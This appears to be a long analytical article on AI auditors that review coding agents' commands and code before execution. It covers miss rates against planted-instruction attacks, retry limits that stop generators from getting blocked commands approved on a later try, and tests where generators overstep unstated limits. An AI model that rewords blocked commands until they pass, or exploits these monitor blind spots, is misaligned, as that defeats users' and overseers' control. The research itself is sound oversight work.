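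Apollo then tested the new version on the attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen set matters most because it shows that the improvement did not come only from memorising the examples. The new misses illustrate the side effects that make any change to a tested auditor risky. Anthropic did not report how the revision affected the false-positive rate.

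In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each, against both companies' products as of July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without an auditor, so it is hard to separate the auditor's contribution from the generator's.

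The Codex results are more informative about auditing. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to just under 6%, stopping roughly two out of three that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time the results came out.

### Why both products limit retries

In both products, the generator can keep working after the auditor blocks a command. It receives notice of the refusal and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the block. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but a generator with a harmful command also gets another chance to have it approved.

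If each attempt has a miss rate *m* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *m* at 7%, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets past the auditor is 1 − 0.93<sup>3</sup>, or about 20%. That chance rises to 52% with ten attempts and 77% with twenty, so an auditor that is likely to catch a single bad command can still be likely to miss one over repeated attempts.

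Both products therefore stop the generator after three blocks in a row. Because one approved action resets that count, each also has a second limit. Claude Code pauses auto mode after 20 blocks in a session and goes back to asking the user. Codex ends the current turn after 10 refusals in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the auditor reviews the retry too.

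Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula is only a guide. Repeating a command would achieve nothing if the auditor always blocked it, but verdicts do vary. Yang and colleagues put the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's auditor three times, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Gomes and McPeak looked for the same problem in Cursor's auditor, and treated a case that it allowed six times and blocked four times as a sign that the rulebook was unclear. A generator that rewords its command after each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, because it isn't repeating the same attempt.

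The limits are weakest in unattended runs. These runs usually have no user to ask, so in the March version Claude Code ended the whole process when the generator reached a limit. According to the November documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the generator continue. This suits users who want a job finished overnight, but it removes the cap on the number of attempts.

### A test with vague requests

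Yang and colleagues also tested the auditors of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, without the vendors' involvement. They gave each generator 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old branches. The requests were harmless but often vague, and each task had an answer key that defined which objects the generator was allowed to change.

Claude Code's auditor missed 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). They also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of permitted actions, respectively. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones, so the test found no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart on these tasks.

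The main reason was that nobody had told the auditors the limits. In one task, the user asked the generator to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The generator proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the auditor agreed. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the relevant limit appeared neither in the request nor in anything the generator had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limit, for example that the generator could act only on the user's own files in a test area, and had the auditors check the same actions again.

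| Auditor | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False-positive rate, original request | False-positive rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The rates for the original requests differ slightly from the earlier ones because the auditors judged the actions afresh.)

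Claude Code's auditor had never seen the rule it broke, but Anthropic's own rulebook treats anything the generator chooses for itself as unauthorised, and that includes picking a colleague's files. The auditor applied this principle less than half the time. These results come from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that is ambiguous by design, so ordinary work probably contains fewer ambiguous cases. They don't contradict the 17% miss rate from March, because a person had already recognised the 52 actions in that test as overreach.

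Replacing the auditor with a stronger model from the same vendor didn't reliably help. The Codex auditor's misses rose from 77 to 82, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, the same change raised false alarms from 23 to 134. OpenAI had reported in April that more powerful models were better at judging both risk and the user's intention. That may hold when the request contains the intention, but a more powerful model still can't identify a limit that nobody has written down.

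Some errors remained even when the limits were stated. Codex's auditor rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage it could do, then approves or blocks it. In one run it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk. It approved 16 of them despite having detected the violation, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. An ordinary program that blocked every action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped all 16.

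The largest improvement came from stating the limits to the generators, before the auditors were involved. With the limits stated, the generators repeated all 128 tasks and proposed no forbidden actions.

### Which model does the auditing

In March, Claude Code's auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model. It did so even if the user had chosen a different model for the session, according to the launch documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. By September the default was Sonnet 5. Anthropic's documentation from that month, *Choose a permission mode*, states that the auditor's model did not depend on the user's choice and stayed the same for the rest of a session once the first request had succeeded.

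The default had exceptions. If the user chose Sonnet 4.6 to write the code, Sonnet 4.6 audited it too, so the two had the same weights. The same usually happened if a company's policy excluded Sonnet 5. Anthropic could also override the default from its own servers.

Sonnet 5 was still the default auditor in late November, but users can now choose the model that audits their sessions. This lets a customer keep a version it has tested for as long as Anthropic offers it. Anthropic has also been moving audits onto its own servers, where they run as part of the session's ordinary requests. Where it has done so, the Sonnet 5 default covers only the actions that the server doesn't review.

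The auditor's rules have changed more often than its model. By September, seven releases of Claude Code had added to the list of actions the auditor blocks by default. One added disabling security tests, and another added altering the session record. Anthropic has also moved some decisions from the auditor to fixed rules. For example, the auditor still judged commands to delete the entire disk or the user's home folder in September, but fixed rules handled them by default by November.

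The model behind Codex's auditor is harder to identify. At launch, the auditor ran on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Purpose-Built Agent Models* that on 16 April OpenAI replaced the name "gpt-5.4" in the auditor's code with "codex-auto-review". The new name separates the auditor from the model that the user picks, but it also lets OpenAI change the auditor's model without changing the name. The official page on Auto-review describes the auditor as a separate Codex agent and doesn't name its model.

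The auditor model in Codex has changed at least once. OpenAI announced in *Белешке о издању* (2026), a Serbian-language page of its release notes, that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on 31 August for anyone signed in through ChatGPT. When Yang and colleagues recorded the traffic for their November study, GPT-5.6 Luna was auditing code from GPT-5.5. OpenAI had recommended Luna as the successor to the small version of GPT-5.4, so the auditor had apparently moved to a newer but smaller line of models.

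The generators have also changed. In the same study, Sonnet 5 audited the newer Sonnet 5.5. Codex's default generator had become GPT-6.2 Sol by late November, according to a guide by Crosley. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier release of Codex, so their miss rates may not apply to either the generator or the auditor that customers get today.

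## Whether checking code is easier than writing it

In Yang and colleagues' tests of Claude Code and Codex, each auditor was an older or smaller model than the generator it checked. Any company that freezes its auditor will eventually have a similar pair, because its generator will improve.

The usual defence of a weaker auditor is that it doesn't need to be able to write the code. It only needs to recognise bad code. People can often recognise a name that they could not have recalled, and *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how well language models check factual answers, treats this as an example of the same asymmetry. Applied to code, the argument has four premises:

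1. Recognising bad code takes less ability than writing good code.
2. The difference is large enough to make up for the capability gap.
3. The auditor has the information it needs to tell good code from bad.
4. When the auditor can't tell, it can refuse the code at an acceptable cost.

Most of the published debate is about whether checking code takes less ability than writing it. For a fixed auditor, the size of the difference matters just as much, because checking could be easier and still be too hard for the auditor.

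### Factoring, a problem with a quick check

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. One way to find them is to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn until one divides it evenly. That takes 23 divisions, ending with 83, which gives 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97.

The gap between checking factors and finding them widens as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. A computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, but finding the pair from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where a solver may have to try many combinations but anyone can check a completed grid.

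In complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, 83 is a certificate for the question "does 8,051 have a divisor between 2 and 100?" The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

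Factoring is an ideal case for a weak auditor. A pocket calculator can check the factors of 8,051 however skilled the mathematician who found them, and it will never need an upgrade. All four premises hold: multiplication is much easier than factoring, the calculator can do it, the numbers contain all the information needed, and the result is never uncertain.

Some programming tasks have outputs that are easier to check than to produce. If a generator has to produce a school timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once, a short program can check the result. But an auditor of the code that makes timetables has to judge what the code will do with any school's data, not just whether one timetable is valid.

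### Claims about every input

"This program never does harm" is a claim about every input the program might receive. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, write claims of this kind as

*H*(*x*) ⟹ *P*(*x*)

*H*(*x*) means that the input *x* meets the stated conditions, and *P*(*x*) means that the program behaves properly on *x*. A counterexample is an input *x*\* for which *H*(*x*\*) is true and *P*(*x*\*) is false. One counterexample refutes the claim that the program behaves properly on every input that meets the conditions, but successful runs prove it only if they cover all of those inputs.

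A clean-up script might have 100 on/off settings and delete customers' records under exactly one combination of them. Anyone who knows the combination can confirm the fault by running the script once on a copy of the data. An auditor that doesn't know it and relies on testing alone may have to try all 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests per second. If the script is safe, no single combination can show that it is.

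Deciding whether a program is safe on every input is a problem in the class co-NP, provided the program finishes quickly and its inputs are limited in length. If such a program is unsafe, a single harmful input is a short proof of that. Nobody has proved whether every safe program of this kind has a short proof of safety, and most computer scientists believe that some do not. Without the limits on running time and input length, no program can decide correctly in every case whether another program is safe.

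Many programs are still easy to recognize as safe. An auditor can see that a script is harmless if it only adds two numbers and prints the total. The theory implies only that some safe programs have no such simple argument for their safety.

Auditing may also require a search. Finding the one harmful combination of settings is slow, like factoring a large number, though confirming it is as quick as multiplying the factors. An auditor that has to find faults without help must do the slow part, so the ease of confirming a fault is little evidence that the auditor will find it.

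### The arguments of Leike and Wentworth

Jan Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. The post defends OpenAI's plans for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Under those plans, AI systems would do most of the alignment research and people would evaluate it, which saves effort only if evaluating the research is easier than producing it. Leike's examples include NP problems, spectators who can tell which team is winning, and shoppers who can compare phones they could never build.

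Leike also estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judge the same papers, they agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence of accurate reviewing than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers can also agree because they have all missed the same error.

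John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the appeal to P and NP is close to circular. Problems in NP are by definition those whose answers are easy to check, so they can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. As a counterexample, Wentworth points out that it is easy to write a program that eventually halts, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt.

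One commenter replied that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The commenter agreed that confirming the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a defender has to cover everything. But once someone points out a flaw, others can usually confirm it easily, so AI systems could point out the flaws. Another commenter objected that this leaves the harder half of the problem unsolved, because confirming one flaw after another doesn't show that none remain.

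A later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024), extends the argument to everyday purchases. Wentworth argues that most household goods have defects that their owners would have paid to avoid but didn't know to look for. In the comments, Wentworth applies the same idea to a client who receives a large piece of code from a contractor and must check that it does the right thing and has no security holes. Leike's post gives a similar example: food supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, because buyers would need a laboratory to check.

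These examples show that checking is often hard, but it can still be easier than writing. Someone who overlooks the flaws in a refrigerator would probably not build a better one. Leike's claim that checking is easier therefore still stands for many ordinary tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leike makes the claim only for "a lot of tasks that we care about".

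Even if checking a program always takes somewhat less ability than writing it, a generator that keeps improving will eventually write programs that are too hard for a fixed auditor to check. A large difference in the ability required would postpone that point, but neither Leike nor Wentworth offers a way to measure the difference for code.

### What the auditor can see, run and refuse

Leike's post makes an exception for code that might break out of its sandbox, because a reviewer can't safely run it to see what happens. This exception applies directly to auditors that work before execution. Leike leaves open whether checking is still easier than writing here, and suggests that rewriting the code from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A weaker auditor can't do this, because if it could write the program itself, the company wouldn't need the stronger generator.

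Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more of the critical problems in code changes, and raised fewer false alarms, when it could see the whole project and run the code than when it saw only the changed lines. An auditor that reviews code before it is executed often lacks this access.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that work is easiest to evaluate when success is a number that goes up, harder when evaluation requires experiments, and probably hardest when people have only their own reasoning to go on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that human judgement is systematically flawed on tasks without clear criteria, so AI-written research will contain errors that nobody detects, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone.

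Some properties of code are very easy to check, and others are very hard. An ordinary program can measure whether a change makes a website faster, but it can't determine whether a user would have wanted certain files deleted. The third premise failed in this way for Yang and colleagues' vague requests, because the auditors mostly lacked information, not ability.

An auditor can refuse code that is unclear to it, but doing so can cause false alarms. These are enough of a problem that Claude Code's auditor rechecks every action it first flags. If a generator's code becomes harder for the auditor to assess, the auditor must either refuse more of it or approve code it can't assess.

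Refusal also works only if the auditor knows it is unsure. A commenter on Wentworth's later post distinguishes code that a reviewer can't follow, which the reviewer can send back, from code that the reviewer confidently misjudges. Refusing when in doubt stops only the first kind.

### Tests with faulty programs

Programming contests allow a direct comparison between writing code and checking it, because a computer can score both. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 faulty programs from Codeforces, a contest site, and asked models to find an input that made each program fail. The best model in early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded for less than 9% of the programs. The researchers estimated from its contest rating that it could have solved about 48% of the problems itself.

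The researchers deliberately chose difficult faults. They preferred programs that had passed all the official tests before a human competitor broke them, and they removed those that random inputs could break within a minute. Even so, it is surprising that showing o3-mini a correct solution alongside the faulty one raised its success rate only from 8.6% to 9.3%, since this means its main difficulty was evidently not in knowing how to solve the problem.

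Models have improved a lot since then. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 173 faulty programs that other models had written for 76 contest problems. Each model had to say whether a program was faulty and, if so, supply a test that the program would fail and a correct program would pass. The researchers also recorded how many of the 76 problems each model could solve.

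| Model | Solved the problem | Recognised the program as faulty | Recognised it and supplied a failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 84% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 79% | 70% |
| Mean of all 12 | 63% | 71% | 50% |

When the models only had to recognise that a program was faulty, ten of the 12 did so at a higher rate than they solved problems. But every program was faulty, so the test didn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag correct code. When they also had to prove the fault with a failing test, only three did better at checking than at writing. An auditor doesn't always need a proof, so its task is probably somewhere between recognising a fault and proving it. The percentages are also not strictly comparable, because problems with several faulty programs counted more than once.

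The models had the most trouble finding an input that exposed a program's fault. When Bansal and colleagues told them that a program was faulty, 86% of the inputs the models proposed were valid, but only 64% exposed the fault. Models that found such an input nearly always worked out the correct output too. This fits the comparison with factoring, since most failures came from not finding the input.

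Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the 12 models at solving problems but eighth at exposing faults, while Sonnet 4.6 was eighth at solving and second at exposing. A company could therefore choose an auditor that writes worse code than its generator but is better at finding faults. The test doesn't show how well Sonnet 4.6 would find Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes, though. A generator that solves 92% of the problems makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to spot.

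Evidence from outside programming is also mixed. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) had small models answer reasoning questions several times and then check their own answers. Checking beat a majority vote by at most a little over five percentage points, and only on questions where the model's answers disagreed. It added almost nothing where the model was fairly or very confident. *The Future of Facts* cites one study that found no advantage for checking on a set of factual questions, and another in which models seemed better at generating than at checking.

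### The Codex reviewer on a smaller budget

The most direct evidence from working software comes from the code reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues expected reviewing code to take less computation than writing it, because finding a correct change often requires a broad search, whereas a reviewer can show that a faulty one is wrong by testing a few specific suspicions. To find out how much less, they gathered problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewing model had pointed out and people had confirmed. They then let the newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, use progressively fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and measured how many of the known problems it still found.

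With a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious problems. More tokens mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. But the reviewer's recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell more steeply as the reviewer was given fewer tokens. Checking with few tokens therefore worked least well on the kind of code that an auditor of AI systems has to check. Part of the difference could come from the test set, if the known problems in Codex's code happened to be harder to find.

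The study could count only problems that somebody had already found, so the measured recall is probably too high. The same limit affects the results for larger budgets, because if the reviewer used its extra time to find a new bug, the researchers couldn't credit the finding without asking a person to check it.

OpenAI's figures from everyday use also cover new findings. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. If each change that drew comments had received only one, about one in six of the changes written entirely by Codex would have been altered after review.

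Trębacz and colleagues take the similarity between 46% and 53% as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code. The figures are closer to precision than to recall, because they describe what happened to the reviewer's comments and leave out the faults it missed. They also only roughly indicate whether the comments were right, since an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

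Even confirming a fault that someone has pointed out can take time. In a talk on the project, Trębacz said that experienced engineers hired to grade the reviewer's comments found it very hard to do so when the code wasn't their own. Trębacz had also dismissed several comments on familiar code as wrong, then discovered after investigating for an hour that the reviewer was right. An AI system that finds faults for people to confirm would save them less work than the clean-up script example suggests.

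The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model given different tasks, and OpenAI expects both to become more capable together. The budget study therefore shows that a model able to write the code can check it with less compute than it took to write. A smaller budget reduces the reviewer's thinking time but not its knowledge of programming, which a weaker model may lack however long it thinks. OpenAI did not test a weaker reviewer or an older, frozen one, and it says that models' ability to verify code has to grow along with their ability to write it.

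## What auditors miss, and whether author and auditor miss the same things

OpenAI could measure its Codex reviewer only against faults that somebody had already found. To count everything an auditor misses, researchers need another way to know which programs are faulty. In the CrossAudit study, Dong used tests hidden from both the generator and the auditor.

### Recall against hidden tests

The generator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It attempted 540 problems that each had a written specification and some visible tests, writing a short Python function for every problem, twice. Dong discarded the 60 programs that failed their visible tests. Of the remaining 1,020 programs, 910 passed the hidden tests and counted as correct, while 110 failed them and counted as defective.

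CrossAudit's usual auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read all 110 defective programs and a random 150 of the correct ones, eight times each. A program counted as flagged if the auditor found a fault serious enough to block it in at least one reading. Dong also pooled these readings with eight by Haiku itself and four by GPT-6 Astra.

| Readings | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 by Terra | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
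| 8 by Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| 20 by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |

(The 4.5% follows from the other figures that Dong gives.)

After eight readings, Terra had missed 77 of the 110 defective programs. The eighth reading raised recall by almost two percentage points, so further readings would probably have found more, though each would have added less than the one before.

The 70% miss rate applies only to faults that the visible tests didn't catch. Those tests had already removed the obvious faults, such as a function that crashes on ordinary input, and left programs that work on the examples people thought to try but fail on others. An auditor usually faces this kind of code in practice, because developers run their tests first. But its recall on these harder faults isn't comparable with recall on a set that still contains the easy ones.

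Terra's recall has to be judged alongside its false-positive rate, because blocking 30% of all programs at random would also give a recall of 30%. Terra did better than random blocking, but with many false alarms. Across all 1,020 programs, eight readings would flag about 33 defective programs and 146 correct ones, a precision of 18%. A single reading would flag about 12 defective programs and 41 correct ones, a precision of 22%. With more readings, false alarms therefore grow somewhat faster than the number of faults found.

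Some of those false alarms might be real faults that the hidden tests miss. To find out, Dong reran Terra on the 150 correct programs and examined the 20 it flagged. When Terra's comments pointed to a specific input, Dong ran the program and the benchmark's solution on that input. The outputs differed for 2 of the 20 programs and matched for 9. The comments on the other 9 gave no usable input. Most of the flags therefore remain unexplained or look like ordinary false alarms.

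An auditor can flag a defective program without identifying the fault. Dong kept the auditor's comments from one reading, in which it commented on 9 of the 110 defective programs. It described the actual failure in 5 to 7 of those 9, depending on how strictly one counts.

OpenAI had met the same trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that Leike, Trębacz and others trained to criticise code. As Dong summarises the results, CriticGPT caught more bugs than people working without help, and graders preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. It also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. But it reported bugs that did not exist, and a person working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than CriticGPT did alone.

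### What moves the result

The wording of the rulebook makes a large difference. Dong's added sentence, which told the auditor to "find what the visible tests do not cover", raised recall over eight readings from 30.0% to 60.9% and the false-positive rate from 16.0% to 36.7%. It is unclear whether the extra flags led to better code. In a smaller test, where the generator revised each program once after the audit, the share of revised programs that passed the hidden tests was about five percentage points higher with the sentence than without it, a difference small enough that it could be chance.

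The choice of model seemed to matter even more, until Dong changed the decision rule. CrossAudit's auditor grades each finding as either a blocker or merely advice, and only blockers count as flags. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did hardly better than chance. When Dong counted findings of any grade, Sonnet's recall overtook Terra's:

| Auditor, eight readings | Recall, blockers only | False-positive rate, blockers only | Recall, any finding | False-positive rate, any finding |
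|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet commented on most of the defective programs but rarely rated its comments serious enough to block anything. When every finding counts, both models flag defective programs about 1.75 times as often as correct ones, so these figures don't show that either is better at telling them apart. A buyer who saw recall under only one rule would draw the wrong conclusion.

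The task description also affects which programs the auditor flags. In a separate study of scientific code, each program carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the task text began with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 68.7% of the correct programs over eight readings, sometimes on the grounds that a single step did not solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the text to make clear that the generator had to deliver only that step, the false positive rate fell to 36.0%, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

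More thinking can improve recall without adding false alarms. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes to Django, a web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Unlike Dong's auditor, these models could run code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. It rejected 6% of the correct changes at every effort level.

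That is a much better operating point than Terra's, although the two studies used different faults. But it was also Shen and colleagues' best result. All nine combinations of model and effort let through at least 45% of the wrong changes, with false-positive rates from 6% to 20%. Shen's company makes a tool that relies on such reviews, so it had no obvious reason to want this result.

### Faults that the specification never settled

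All three pooled models missed 57 of Dong's 110 defective programs on every reading. For 44 of those 57, two AI raters agreed that the specification did not determine which result would pass the hidden tests.

Suppose a specification asks for the second-largest number in a list, and the list is 9, 9, 4. One programmer would return 9 and another 4, and both can defend their choice. If the hidden tests accept only 4, a program that returns 9 counts as defective, but an auditor that reads the specification has no grounds to flag it. A more capable auditor wouldn't either, so part of the limit on recall comes from ambiguous specifications.

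The size of that part is uncertain. One of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the studies and wrote the rating instructions, and no person rated any of the programs. An earlier classification of the same 57 programs attributed the defects in 46 of them to inputs that the visible tests happened not to include. A third model, given a slightly different question, rated the specification unsettled for 38. The best outside support is a list of 12 badly specified problems that researchers compiled separately by hand. Eleven of those appear among Dong's defective programs, and the two raters had already called nine of the eleven unsettled.

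Auditors can still flag a fault when the specification is unsettled. The raters put 68 of the 110 defective programs in this category, and when Dong pooled 40 readings by six models and model settings, 43 of the 68 were flagged at least once. A flag may reflect a guess about what the tests expect, or it may be a response to the ambiguity itself.

Dong then tried to repair the specifications for 32 of the missed programs. He gave a model the inputs on which each program failed, and the model wrote a rule to fill the gap. The auditor then read the same code again with the longer specification. It correctly described the fault in all 9 cases where the new rule did not contradict the hidden tests, and in none of the 23 where the rule was wrong. This suggests that a complete specification would make some of these faults visible, but the 9 successes came from only five problems.

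The Django results have the same weakness. An AI rater judged that the original bug report clearly required the behaviour in question in only 6 of the 55 wrong changes and did not require it in 32. Some of the reviewers' apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable approvals.

Ordinary work has no hidden tests, but users have expectations they never wrote down, such as which colleagues' files an agent should leave alone. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had AI agents rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their published manuals, and found ambiguities and omissions even in manuals that people have relied on for years. In their method, an agent lists every point the manual omits or leaves unclear, and a person decides each one before any agent writes code. An auditor can then check the program against those decisions.

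### What deterministic checks catch and miss

Dong compared CrossAudit's auditor with its deterministic checks on small scientific reports. Each report was packaged with the program behind it, the program's inputs, a run log and a results file, and it had to cite where every number came from. Dong made a clean and a faulty version of each of 74 such packages.

In 49 of the faulty versions, the documents contradicted one another, for example because two digits of a result were swapped in the report. The deterministic check, which compares each number with its cited source, flagged all 49. In the other 25, Dong had written the same false number into the log, the results file and the report. The check flagged none of these because the documents agreed.

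The auditor flagged 23 of the 25 and gave a sound reason for 21 of them, usually after working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. But it also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages, while the deterministic check flagged none. Eight of those 12 flags were right, because Dong had accidentally left small errors in packages meant to be clean. The other four were based on wrong calculations or on a syntax error that wasn't there.

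The auditor's advantage depended on which deterministic check it was compared with. Rerunning each program and checking its output against the report caught 70 of the 74 faults, including most of the consistently false reports. A deterministic check, like a formal proof, guarantees only the property it was designed to establish, so checking that documents agree does not show that they are true.

On tables of scientific data, an ordinary program and the auditor each found faults that the other missed. The program, which Dong based on each table's documentation, flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables and no clean ones. The auditor flagged 65 of the faulty tables and 4 of 140 clean ones. Together they caught 112. The auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which an ordinary program can find with a few lines of code. It did better when a fault required some understanding of the subject. In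 one table, Dong had converted the average radius of three atoms to a different unit, and the auditor pointed out that the average could not be 1.6 when the radii spanned 135 picometres.

### Reviews that make correct code worse

A false alarm wastes time, and if someone acts on it, it can also damage working code. In August 2026, LeadDev told engineering managers in *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* that the wrong AI reviewer breaks more than it fixes. The article is based on an experiment in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming problems and then reviewed their own and each other's solutions. Hidden tests determined whether the final program was correct.

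| Writer | Passed without review | Passed after review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Passed after review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it broke more than four times as many programs as it fixed. In one case it replaced a working method for computing medians with one that failed.

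GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably when it reviewed them, so an equally capable reviewer can help. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Xiang's statement, quoted by LeadDev, that the reviewer should always be the more capable model. The reviewers also couldn't run the code, and they had to submit a complete final program every time, with no separate step for deciding whether to change anything. Xiang and colleagues suspect that this encouraged GPT-5.5 to rewrite programs it should have left alone. LeadDev mentions neither the self-reviews nor the ban on running code.

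An auditor that only allows or blocks code can't break a program in this way. But a block usually sends the generator back to revise its work, and that revision can break the program. *How AI code review can make correct code worse*, from the AI company Imbue, describes an experiment in which one model wrote the code, a review tool commented on it, and another model acted on the comments.

In one of Imbue's cases, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colour values. The reviewer reasonably asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding, and an existing test began to fail. Sonnet concluded that the failure was unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

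Reviews rarely led to working code being broken. Imbue ran the review on 15 solutions that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them, and one solution ended up broken. Across the larger experiment, the average score did not change significantly. The worst damage happened when Sonnet was given long explanations with the comments. In one task, it changed 113 lines in response to a full review, and its solution went from passing 16 of 17 tests to passing 8. Given only a summary of the same review, it changed four lines and broke nothing. Allowing Sonnet to skip any issue it wasn't confident about prevented the severe failures.

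After a block, CrossAudit also limits the damage by refusing any revision that changes files outside the part under audit and by warning the auditor if the generator has deleted a check or skipped a test. These safeguards wouldn't have stopped Sonnet's change to the rounding, which was in the file Sonnet had to work on.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

An auditor is most useful if it catches what the generator overlooked. Whether it does depends on how often the two go wrong in the same places. Engineers first studied this question with human programmers. They hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, two would seldom fail on the same input, and the vote would almost always be right.

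John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

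*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification and varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of these programs never failed on the million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

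Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, because a circle with the longest side as its diameter already contains them. The programs therefore rejected points that did fit.

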